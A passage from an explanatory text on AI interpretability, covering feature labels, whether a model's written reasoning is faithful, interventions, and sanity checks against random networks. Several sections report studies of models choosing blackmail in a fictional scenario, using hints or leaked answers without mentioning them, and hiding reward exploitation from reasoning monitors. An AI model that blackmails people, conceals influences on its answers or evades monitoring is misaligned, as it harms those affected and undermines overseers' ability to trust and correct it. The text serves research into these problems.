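A system that only repeated the published analysis from memory should do equally well at every α. Accuracy fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so both systems did use the evidence. But accuracy barely fell at lower values of α, even though less than a third of the mixture was real at α = 0.7. It is unclear from this experiment whether enough of the pattern survived the noise or the systems filled in the missing parts from memory.

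They also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should change the model's predictions very little, so the size of the change is used as the distance between them. The silhouette score, a standard measure, rates a grouping from −1 to 1, with higher scores when distances are short within groups and long between them. A head with an average distance of 0.20 to its own group and 0.25 to the nearest other group scores (0.25 − 0.20) / 0.25 = 0.2.

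For the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2, the experts' groups scored 0.21 and random groups −0.28. The Claude agent's groups averaged 0.03, so they were better than chance but much looser than the experts'. Because the score is based on GPT-2's behaviour, the agent could not raise it just by using the right vocabulary. But the score tests only which heads belong together, so an agent could group them perfectly and still describe every group falsely.

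### The decisions that remain

The person who writes the prompt decides what kind of answer the language model can give. Jin and colleagues told the language model that each feature activates on some word, part of a word or concept. They didn't let it reply that it found no pattern, so even a feature that stands for nothing a person could name will get a label.

Someone also chooses the examples. For the round shapes, the strongest activation in each of the 15 passages was between 40.75 and 55.5, so none of the passages given to the language model activated the feature only weakly. The designer could add weaker passages, or passages that look similar but don't activate the feature. In the test, passages about a round of applause and a round of golf would distinguish a label about shapes from one about words far better than passages about Facebook would.

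The choice of score depends on which mistakes matter most for the task. A designer who wants one feature for making a chatbot more outgoing can ignore the 35 features that the language model wrongly rejected, but must be able to trust the one they pick. An auditor who wants to report that a model has no feature for a certain behaviour should be more concerned about wrong rejections, because a single one could make the report false.

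Zhang and colleagues ended up having one psychologist check the language model's verdicts and three psychologists settle the uncertain cases. If the check covers only the features that the model kept, people have 286 candidates to read instead of 723, but they miss 35 features that the psychologists wanted and the model rejected. The designer could also read a random sample of the rejected features to estimate how many good ones the model missed, and then decide whether to read the rest. The 35 features are about 8% of the 437 that the model rejected, so a sample of 60 should contain about five.

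## Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning step by step in ordinary language before they answer. Anyone can read this text without the labels that features need or the natural language autoencoder that translates activations into English. Most people take it as an account of how the model reached its answer.

The words in a model's written reasoning are evidence, and the claim that the model did what they describe is a hypothesis about that evidence. A designer who labels a feature knows that someone had to think of the label, but people reading a model's reasoning rarely notice that they are interpreting it. Phrases such as "hmm" and "aha!" also encourage readers to attribute human qualities to the model. TechTalks' *Why we misinterpret LLM 'reasoning'* (2025) quotes researchers who warn that a model doesn't necessarily use these phrases for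 the same purposes as people, even if its text looks like human scratch work.

### How a text can help without explaining

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it runs the same calculation on everything written so far and adds the result to the end. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text after k tokens, M is the model, and ⊕ means joining one piece of text to another. The model can recompute its earlier activations from the text, so the text is the only thing that carries information from one round to the next. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add one word to a whiteboard each time. That person would write down whatever they needed next, perhaps in private abbreviations, and would leave out most of what they had worked out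 in their head.

They also give an example from mathematics. A program calculates the Catalan numbers, which occur in counting problems, and prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It gets the last number from the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

The program needs the earlier numbers, but someone who sees only the printed sequence can't tell how it calculated 42. Another program might add 10 to every number it prints and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. It would print 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, although every number is wrong if read literally.

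Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation, but their examples show only that a useful text could be incomplete or encoded. Experiments are needed to find out whether the texts of real models are like this.

### Can readers tell which step mattered?

Three of the four researchers behind *State over Tokens* had earlier run such an experiment. They deleted one sentence from the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B had written for a school mathematics problem, then had the same model regenerate a later sentence. Another language model rated how similar the two versions were in meaning. If the meaning had changed, the researchers counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one.

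They then showed people a text up to some target sentence, marked four earlier sentences, and asked which one the target depended on. Only one of the four was correct by the deletion test. As a hint, participants also saw how the new version of the target began. Eighty people answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, when guessing would give 25%. The best participant got 48%. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but this majority choice was correct for only 40% of them, or 10 questions. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, which no whole number of questions out of 25 would produce.)

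In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. In the target sentence, the model multiplies 4 by 20 to get the number of sheep in Charleston. Most people said this step depended on the earlier sentence that gives the 4, "Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle." But the model had repeated that fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention made no difference, while deleting "Seattle has 20 sheep" did. The deletion test therefore counted these participants' answer as wrong, even though the calculation needs the fact they picked.

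In another problem, a man buys 16 glasses, with a discount on every second one. The model reaches a total of $64, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the sentence that calculates the discounted price. The correct choice was the first sentence of the text, "Okay, let's see". Without it, the model went straight to stating the total cost.

These two sentences have no obvious connection in meaning, and there may be none. The researchers had the model always write its most probable next token. Suppose "Wait" had a probability of 51% and "Therefore" 49%. Deleting a short, harmless sentence could shift each by two points and make "Therefore" more probable. The test would then record a complete change of meaning, although a model that sampled its words from these probabilities would behave almost the same with or without the sentence. We don't know how many of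 the 50 correct answers came from near-ties like this, but each one that did would have made the participants look worse.

Even so, the participants weren't just guessing. They scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9% on Qwen's. The score on Qwen's texts is below chance, so the wrong sentences in them must often have looked better than the right one. The participants weren't specialists in language models, though 68 of the 80 had seen reasoning text before. Neither that experience nor a background in science or technology was linked to better scores.

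### Other ways to define "mattered"

Deleting a sentence is only one way to test whether it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead restart the model many times from just before a step and from just after it, and compare how often it reaches its original answer:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V is the probability of the original answer given the text s before the step, and Q is its probability after step a is added. In a geometry problem, a small Qwen model wrote two sentences that look equally important on the page. The first said that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this left the probability unchanged. The second, which came later, said that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Du and colleagues used 50 restarts, so this means that roughly 47 restarts ended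 in the original answer instead of 26.

Du and colleagues also asked language models to judge which steps mattered, which were only about 2% of the steps in their texts. The best judge scored about one-ninth of the ceiling set by measurement error. Training judges for the task helped a lot with texts that ended in a wrong answer, but the trained judges still reached only 10% to 20% of the ceiling when the answer was right. So lack of expertise can't be the only reason participants scored poorly in the sentence-picking experiment, although the two studies measured importance differently.

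The choice of easy mathematics probably did matter. Du and colleagues found that texts for easier problems were less likely to contain any step that changed the outcome, while texts for competition problems nearly always had one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's answer often becomes fixed well before the text ends, frequently within a single step. Stopping the text there shortened it by up to 55% and hardly affected performance. The later steps don't change the probability of the answer, though they may read like careful checking.

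A step can be necessary even when its measured importance is zero. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340. If it writes this in every restart, the step scores zero because the model would have written it anyway. But changing 340 to 350 would probably make the final answer wrong. Du and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. A low score therefore can't by itself show that the model ignores a step.

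In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address a related problem, that a model often writes a deleted idea again a few sentences later. They resample the text until the idea no longer appears anywhere, then check whether the outcome has changed. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The sentences about survival are therefore poor evidence that the models resorted to blackmail in order to survive, although a reader would naturally draw that conclusion from them. Something like self-preservation may still influence the models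 without appearing in the text.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) likewise found that sentences about planning or uncertainty affected the outcome more than calculations did. That might help explain the glasses question, in which most participants chose a calculation. But Du and colleagues found that calculations were among the steps most likely to matter when a model in thinking mode answered correctly.

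The strongest evidence that models use what they write comes from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six facts about invented words, so the model couldn't know the answers from its training, and told it to state each step. They then used activation patching to replace the activations at one stated step with those from a run in which that step had a different result. If the model uses the step, its final answer should change to a specific word that the researchers can predict. It did so in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at an unrelated place in the text. For a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the rate was 68% on chains of two facts but only 30% on chains of six.

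When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the written word instead of the activations, the larger model's answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that editing text overstates faithfulness. They may be right, but they replaced activations at only one layer at a time, so the model might still have picked up the original word from earlier layers. If it did, replacing activations understates faithfulness. Either way, most of the stated steps affected the answer as their meaning would suggest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning text is never faithful. However, the tasks were artificial, and the instructions practically forced the model to work in steps.

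### Influences the text leaves out

A model's written reasoning can be accurate in every step it includes and still omit something that changed the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." If the answer switches to B, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that planted cues changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer.

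Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The text acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of a model's runs of this kind, and the rate depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate also depends on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same runs gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

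A simple keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But training may simply reward final answers for presenting the solution, not for recounting how the model reached it. A keyword is also weak evidence that a model acknowledged the hint's influence. A model might write "The professor suggests B, but I'll check for myself" and then choose B because of the professor.

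Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects the text when the text doesn't mention it. They took 40 questions where a hint had made the model give the hinted answer more often, by at least ten percentage points, and chose one text for each that gave this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, gave the model the first part of the text, and let it continue 100 times. The more of the text they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, was also 30% less common in texts written with a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which many small choices favour the hinted answer, so a person who checks the text sentence by sentence may find nothing wrong.

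Even a text that mentions the hint can be misleading. Du and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to judge who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of its texts contained at least one step that changed the likely verdict, compared with only 15% when there was a hint. In the other 85%, the verdict was more or less settled before the reasoning began, whatever the text said about the hint.

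### Explanation or warning sign

Levy and colleagues list Barez and colleagues (2025) among the researchers who argue against treating reasoning text as a faithful explanation. People who do so may try to fix the wrong thing. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's article *When AI cannot reliably explain itself* quotes researchers who imagine a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a sign. The car's reasoning text reports no obstacles ahead, so the engineers look for a fault in detection when the fault is in classification.

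Korbak and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest use of reasoning text. They call monitoring it "a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". Their argument requires the text to reveal problems often enough to be worth reading, but not to be a complete explanation.

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a model uses a leaked answer in 100 of 1,000 runs, and its written reasoning mentions this in 25 of those runs and in no others. Someone who reads all 1,000 texts will discover the leak. But if they pick one of the 975 texts that don't mention it and conclude that the model solved that problem honestly, there is still a 7.7% chance (75 in 975) that it used the leaked answer. The missing mention is weak evidence about that run, because the chance was only 10% before they read the text.

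Monitoring works much less well if mentions become rarer. Young reports that when reinforcement learning had led models to exploit hints for reward, their written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. At that rate, at most one or two of the 100 runs would include a mention. Training can therefore remove the warning signs without removing the behaviour, which is one reason to call the opportunity fragile. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor.

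Du and colleagues cite research which found that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. A hint in a multiple-choice question gives the model an answer it can adopt without reasoning, so hint experiments may make monitoring look worse than it would be for a long and difficult task. I would give this argument limited weight, since a dangerous shortcut may also need very little reasoning.

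People can check an argument without knowing whether it caused the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people read short reasoning texts by GPT-5, some with a planted error. With plain step-by-step texts, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported one in 7.7% of the correct texts. But they agreed poorly about which step led most directly to the answer, scoring 0.30 on a measure similar to kappa. The error figures rest on fewer than 50 judgements. The texts also averaged about four steps, so people may do worse with texts of several hundred steps.

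A reader of the sheep problem can therefore say that the facts match the question, the multiplication is right and the total follows. They can also report that a text mentions a hint or a plan to blackmail someone, and treat that as a reason to investigate. They need an intervention to support a claim that a certain step led the model to its answer, or that something missing from the text had no influence.

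Macar and colleagues studied how Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. When it rejects an applicant, the model might write that the person is overqualified, which an auditor can check against the résumé. It will almost never write that the applicant's name, and the gender or ethnicity it suggests, played a part. To find out whether the name affected the decision, the auditor has to change it, leave the rest of the résumé alone, and run the model many times with each version.

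## Testing an interpretation against the model

An auditor who changes the name on a résumé and runs the model again is testing an interpretation. Designers can test hypotheses about a model's internal features in much the same way. The label "duties with a deadline", for example, still needs such a test, because the designer wrote it to fit contracts and notices they had already read.

### Predictions that could fail

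A useful test starts from a prediction that will probably fail if the label is wrong. If this label is right, "Return the book by Friday" should activate the feature and "Return the book in good condition" should not. The designer can collect new passages of both kinds, preferably from sources not used to write the label, such as school letters, and count how often the prediction is right.

This test only shows when the feature is active. To find out what the feature does, the designer has to intervene on it. If the feature helps the model write about deadlines, strengthening it after "The tenant must return the keys" should make "by" and "before" more probable as the next word. The designer should also separately add a random direction of the same strength to the activations. If that makes those words just as probable, the first result is not evidence for the label.

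The designer also needs to look for other labels that predict the same results. A feature that responds only to dates and days of the week would pass every test so far. "The concert is on Friday" mentions a day but no duty, so the two labels predict different results for it. Running the model on sentences like this can show which label is better.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internal workings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It gives the invented example of a model that translates English into Spanish. In the model's training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el". If the neuron detects doctors, the model is choosing a gender by profession, which may be an unwanted bias. If it detects men, the model is just expressing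 the gender it was given. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, and only new sentences about female doctors or male teachers can show which is right.

Lee and colleagues cite a feature connected with refusing requests, which researchers had identified from chat conversations. It failed to generalise when they gave the same model ordinary web text. Testing the feature's label on more chats would not have revealed this failure.

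### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known intervention of this kind tested the attribution graph for the question about Dallas. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that the Texas feature was active before Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". They inferred that the model first works out the state and then recalls its capital. If so, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should make the model answer "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Texas feature and put in the California one, the model answered "Sacramento".

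The prediction was impressive because it named a particular word. Suppose the feature had nothing to do with Texas and only helped the model recall some state capital. Disturbing it might then have produced any of the 50 capitals, so the chance of "Sacramento" would have been about 2%. If the chance was 80% under the original hypothesis, the result favours that hypothesis by 40 to 1. Predicting only that the answer would change would have been much weaker, since almost any damage to the model could change it.

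But the same result doesn't rule out a hypothesis that also predicts "Sacramento". Perhaps the first feature only promotes the word "Austin" and the second only promotes "Sacramento", and neither stands for a state. A researcher could test this by asking for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas. The swap should turn "Houston" into "Los Angeles" if the features stand for states, but probably not if they only promote the names of capitals.

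Another limit remains whatever the choice of question. The features belong to the replacement model from *Circuit Tracing*, but the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld point out that if the replacement misrepresented the original's computation, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear, so the test is partly independent of the replacement. They conclude that this reduces the problem without removing it, which seems right. The experiment shows that a certain change to the original's activations has the predicted effect, but the original's computation may not divide into the same features.

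### Tests on random networks

An analysis can also produce a convincing explanation of a mechanism that the model doesn't have. Researchers can check for this by running the same analysis on a null model, a system they know lacks the mechanism. They usually use a network with the same architecture but random weights.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation of that learning should change when the weights do. In the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for instance, the gradients are w₁ and w₂, so new weights give a new explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared a trained network's maps with those produced after randomising its weights, either all at once or one layer at a time. According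 to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, were independent of both the weights and the training data. A method that only traced the outline of a dog would have the same fault, because it would produce the same sensible-looking map for any network.

The result of such a test depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the comparison with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. This time Guided Backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. A map that highlights whatever stands out may look like a good map when the image contains a single object, but when there are several, a good map has to highlight the one that determines the answer.

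*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. The researchers took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made copies with random weights, and trained autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and random networks. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored each label by how well it helped a language model recognise which words activated its feature.

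The scores from the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, so the test can work in some cases. But for a large model, high scores alone would give a designer no reason to think that the features came from anything the model had learned.

A random network gives a word the same starting numbers every time it occurs. Enough of that pattern may survive the random layers for an autoencoder to find a feature for a single word, such as "round". The label "the word 'round'" would then be correct and score well. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they gave each occurrence of a word new random numbers. The scores fell almost to chance, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

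Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks that the scores had missed. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread over different words. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2 bits. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random networks, it tended to stay low. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders find something extra in trained models.

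### Interventions need a comparison too

Labels can be unreliable, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give reasons to doubt interventions too. They left the language model unchanged and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, each feature's direction started out random and could move only a limited distance from there during training.

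They then tried to edit facts. For the word "Paris", they replaced some feature strengths with those from "Tokyo", aiming to change the model's output for the country to Japan while keeping its output for the language as French. On a score that combines both aims, the fully trained autoencoder got 0.72 and the restricted one 0.73. Success at this kind of editing therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

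The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the restricted directions weren't really random. Each only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction of length 1 could still gain a perpendicular component of up to 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, which is still surprisingly high but clearly worse than the trained autoencoder's score.

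The editing procedure may explain part of the high scores. It trains a mask to select which of 73,728 features to transfer, and a search over that many features can often find a combination that works. The test that replaced Texas with California was harder to pass by luck, because the interpretation fixed the feature to change and the expected result in advance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, mostly the frequent ones, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well even when most of its features are wrong. Researchers can't run this check on a real language model because they don't have a list of its true features.

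### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. Several correlations had a p-value below 0.05, meaning a correlation at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

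A designer who tests ten directions in each of 12 layers gets 120 correlations. Even if none of the directions is related to the reviews, about 120 × 0.05 = 6 will pass the 0.05 threshold. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or 99.8%. A designer who reports the six best directions and leaves out the other 114 will appear to have discovered something. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each correlation then needs a p-value below about 0.0004, and the chance of any false finding drops below 5%.

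The correction doesn't help with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. Suppose a probe on a trained model can tell positive reviews from negative ones 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with 1,000 test reviews the gap is too large to be luck. But if a probe on a network with random weights gets 68%, training the model has added only 4 points. Reviews contain words like "awful", and a random network can pass on enough information about them for the probe to use.

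To test whether those 4 points mean anything, the designer can repeat the analysis on many random networks. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks reach 72% or more, then p = 8/101, or about 0.08, so the result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with 100 random ones in this way on three tasks. For film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The trained BERT may still have learned something about film reviews, because its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers, and a test can miss a real but modest difference.

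The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. The model's initial numbers for each word, before any layer processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's later layers did significantly better than the random ones, so the model does seem to build up some knowledge of geography. But someone who compared it only with guessing would have credited its layers with knowledge that was already in the initial numbers.

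### Four kinds of failure

The same paper separates four failures that people often call unreliability. The first is estimation error, where the result would change with another sample of data, another random seed or a proper correction for the number of tests. The six false correlations are an example. More data and better statistics can usually fix estimation error.

Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the model badly. For example, the logical function XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. If a designer tries to explain it with a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, the best fit gives both inputs a weight of zero and predicts 0.5 in all four cases. More data won't improve this fit. The designer needs a different kind of explanation, and will only notice this by measuring the error of the best fit.

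A claim may not match what was measured, even if the numbers are accurate. A probe measures whether someone could extract information from the activations. Saying that the model computes or uses this information is a different claim, and the random networks show that it can be false. Comparing the model with a null model exposes many of these errors, but not all. A trained model might add information that a probe can read but no later layer uses, so a claim about use still needs to be tested with an intervention.

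The paper treats the remaining failure, non-identifiability, as the most fundamental. It occurs when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, no matter how much evidence the designer collects. In the paper's small example, an input X is either 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table shows the outputs of the full network and of four possible circuits, with every unit outside each circuit held at zero.

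| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full network** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who looks only at ordinary inputs will find that three circuits match the network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both units together. Choosing the simplest doesn't settle which is right, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. It would also rule out the circuit with both units, which is the only one that still matches when the designer forces A or B to 1. Until someone runs those interventions, the designer can report that either unit would be enough, but not that the network uses A.

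In this case, intervening in more ways solved the problem. In other cases, the designer has allowed explanations so flexible that many of them fit the same data, and it helps to restrict them, for example by permitting only very simple probes. The designer should report that restriction as an assumption.

### One small network, 45,543 explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations of a tiny network trained to compute XOR. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit.

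A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The outputs are the same, but the units in the middle compute different things.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logical steps, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms got perfect scores, in a total of 159 different placements. A perfect score on an intervention test therefore did not rule out a different explanation with the same score.

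The figure of 45,543 somewhat overstates the problem. It counts two circuits as different even if one only adds a connection to the other, and a designer might well consider them the same explanation. The network also has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. But the two algorithms both passed, and they differ by more than an extra connection.

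In these experiments, larger networks allowed more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because it left the network with fewer spare units. Language models do a huge number of tasks, so the same effect might reduce the number of explanations for them, though nobody has shown that it continues at that scale. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

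### When an intervention opens a new path

An intervention can also mislead by producing the predicted behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over this problem in subspace patching, where researchers patch only one direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. The method suits cases where a model spreads one piece of information over many units. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that such a patch can activate a dormant pathway, so that the explanation misrepresents the mechanism.

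An invented network shows how that could happen. Its output is c + 3b, and it answers "yes" if the output is positive. The number c is 1 for one type of input and −1 for the other. Because b is always zero, c alone determines the answer. A third number, a, always equals c, but no later part of the network uses a.

A designer who doesn't know about c studies the pair (a, b), which is (1, 0) for the first type of input and (−1, 0) for the second. The designer picks the direction that points equally along a and b. While the network processes an input of the second type, the designer replaces the pair's component in that direction with the component from an input of the first type. This adds 1 to both numbers, changing the pair from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Since b is now 1, the output is −1 + 3 = 2 and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

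The flip happened as the designer predicted, but the network never uses b on ordinary inputs. The patch moved information from the first number in the pair, which has no effect on the answer, to b, which normally carries no information. Patching the whole pair would have revealed this, because it changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which leaves b at zero and the answer unchanged.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, defending distributed alignment search, a method that uses gradients to search for such directions. They argued, among other things, that its explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once both sides state what they want an explanation for.

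That shows less than it seems to. In the invented network, a designer who wants to control the answer can use the direction, and it works every time. But a designer who wants to remove the behaviour might set both a and b to zero and find that nothing changed, because c is still there. The designer needs to know about the dormant path to tell that the direction is useful for controlling the answer but not for removing the behaviour.

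### Useful explanations and true ones

The dispute reflects a broader disagreement about what interpretability research is for. Pragmatists treat an explanation as a tool and judge it by whether people can use it to predict or change what the model does. Lee and colleagues mention Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for computer code. Strengthening features related to regular expressions, a notation for searching text, improved a model's performance on examples that needed regular expressions. A pragmatist can accept those features without asking whether they are the model's own units of computation.

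On this view, 45,543 explanations need not be a problem. Physicists describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, whichever is more convenient. The two posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations in interpretability might coexist in a similar way.

Realists think that a network implements a particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. This view is appealing because we can read every number in the network. If a network computes XOR by one method, someone who says it uses another is mistaken, even if the mistake never leads to a wrong prediction. It could lead to one, though, because explanations that agree on every input tested so far can disagree on new ones.

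*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists but argues that both pragmatists and realists need to test their interpretations. Realists can't claim to have found the true mechanism while incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, and pragmatists need null models because a tool can seem useful even when a random one would have worked just as well. If a random direction had improved the code as much as the features for regular expressions did, the improvement could not be credited to those features.

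The pragmatic view is easier to defend for most everyday purposes, since a designer can check whether an explanation is useful but may never be able to show that it is the only one. The view works less well when people want assurance about situations that haven't occurred yet. Nobody can measure in advance how useful an explanation will be in those situations, so it matters whether it describes the mechanism that will operate in them.

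### Which comparison, which inputs, and when to stop

Testing an interpretation still requires judgement, because somebody must choose the null model. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered. Keeping the trained word representations and randomising only the later layers, as in the experiment with place names, tests whether those layers added anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would find a pattern even in random labels.

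Guessing is sometimes the right baseline for a probe. Suppose a hospital stores a model's activations, and a probe can tell from them whether a patient smokes with 72% accuracy, compared with 68% for a random network and 50% for guessing. Only the 4-point gain over the random network supports the claim that the model has learned to recognise smokers. But a privacy officer should worry about the full 22-point gain over guessing, because the information can leak whether or not training put it there.

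The designer also chooses the threshold. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a designer who wants a p-value of 0.01 needs at least 99 random networks. Even a tiny p-value shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Whether a 4-point difference is large enough to matter depends on how people will use the result. A designer who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can always choose one that their favourite interpretation passes.

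Choosing which inputs to test means deciding how broad the claim should be. The feature for refusals may have deserved its label in chats, but it would be a mistake to leave "in chats" out of the claim. A designer who has tested the feature only on contracts and school letters can say so, and leave others to test it on poetry.

The designer of a test has to stop searching for rival interpretations at some point, before all of them have been ruled out. In the network with units A and B, there were only four circuits to consider, and it was clear which interventions would distinguish them. In a large network, redundant pathways may appear in some contexts but not others, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding the right interventions an open problem.

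Testing can reasonably stop when the remaining explanations would all lead to the same decision. Suppose the team with the hospital model has ruled out a recording error as the reason the hour of a blood test matters. If the hospital would use the model whether the reason is worried doctors or the emergency department, it doesn't need to know which is true. If the hospital later wants to sell the model to another hospital that has no emergency department, the team will have to start testing again.

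## Checking the analysts' own judgement

Random networks and interventions test an interpretation against the model, but the designer still decides which examples to show, which results to report and what counts as a pass. After months of work on an interpretation, most designers want it to pass. This can affect the outcome even if they are honest, because they can defend each choice on its own. The usual remedies take some of these choices away from the designer or at least make them visible.

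### Choosing the examples

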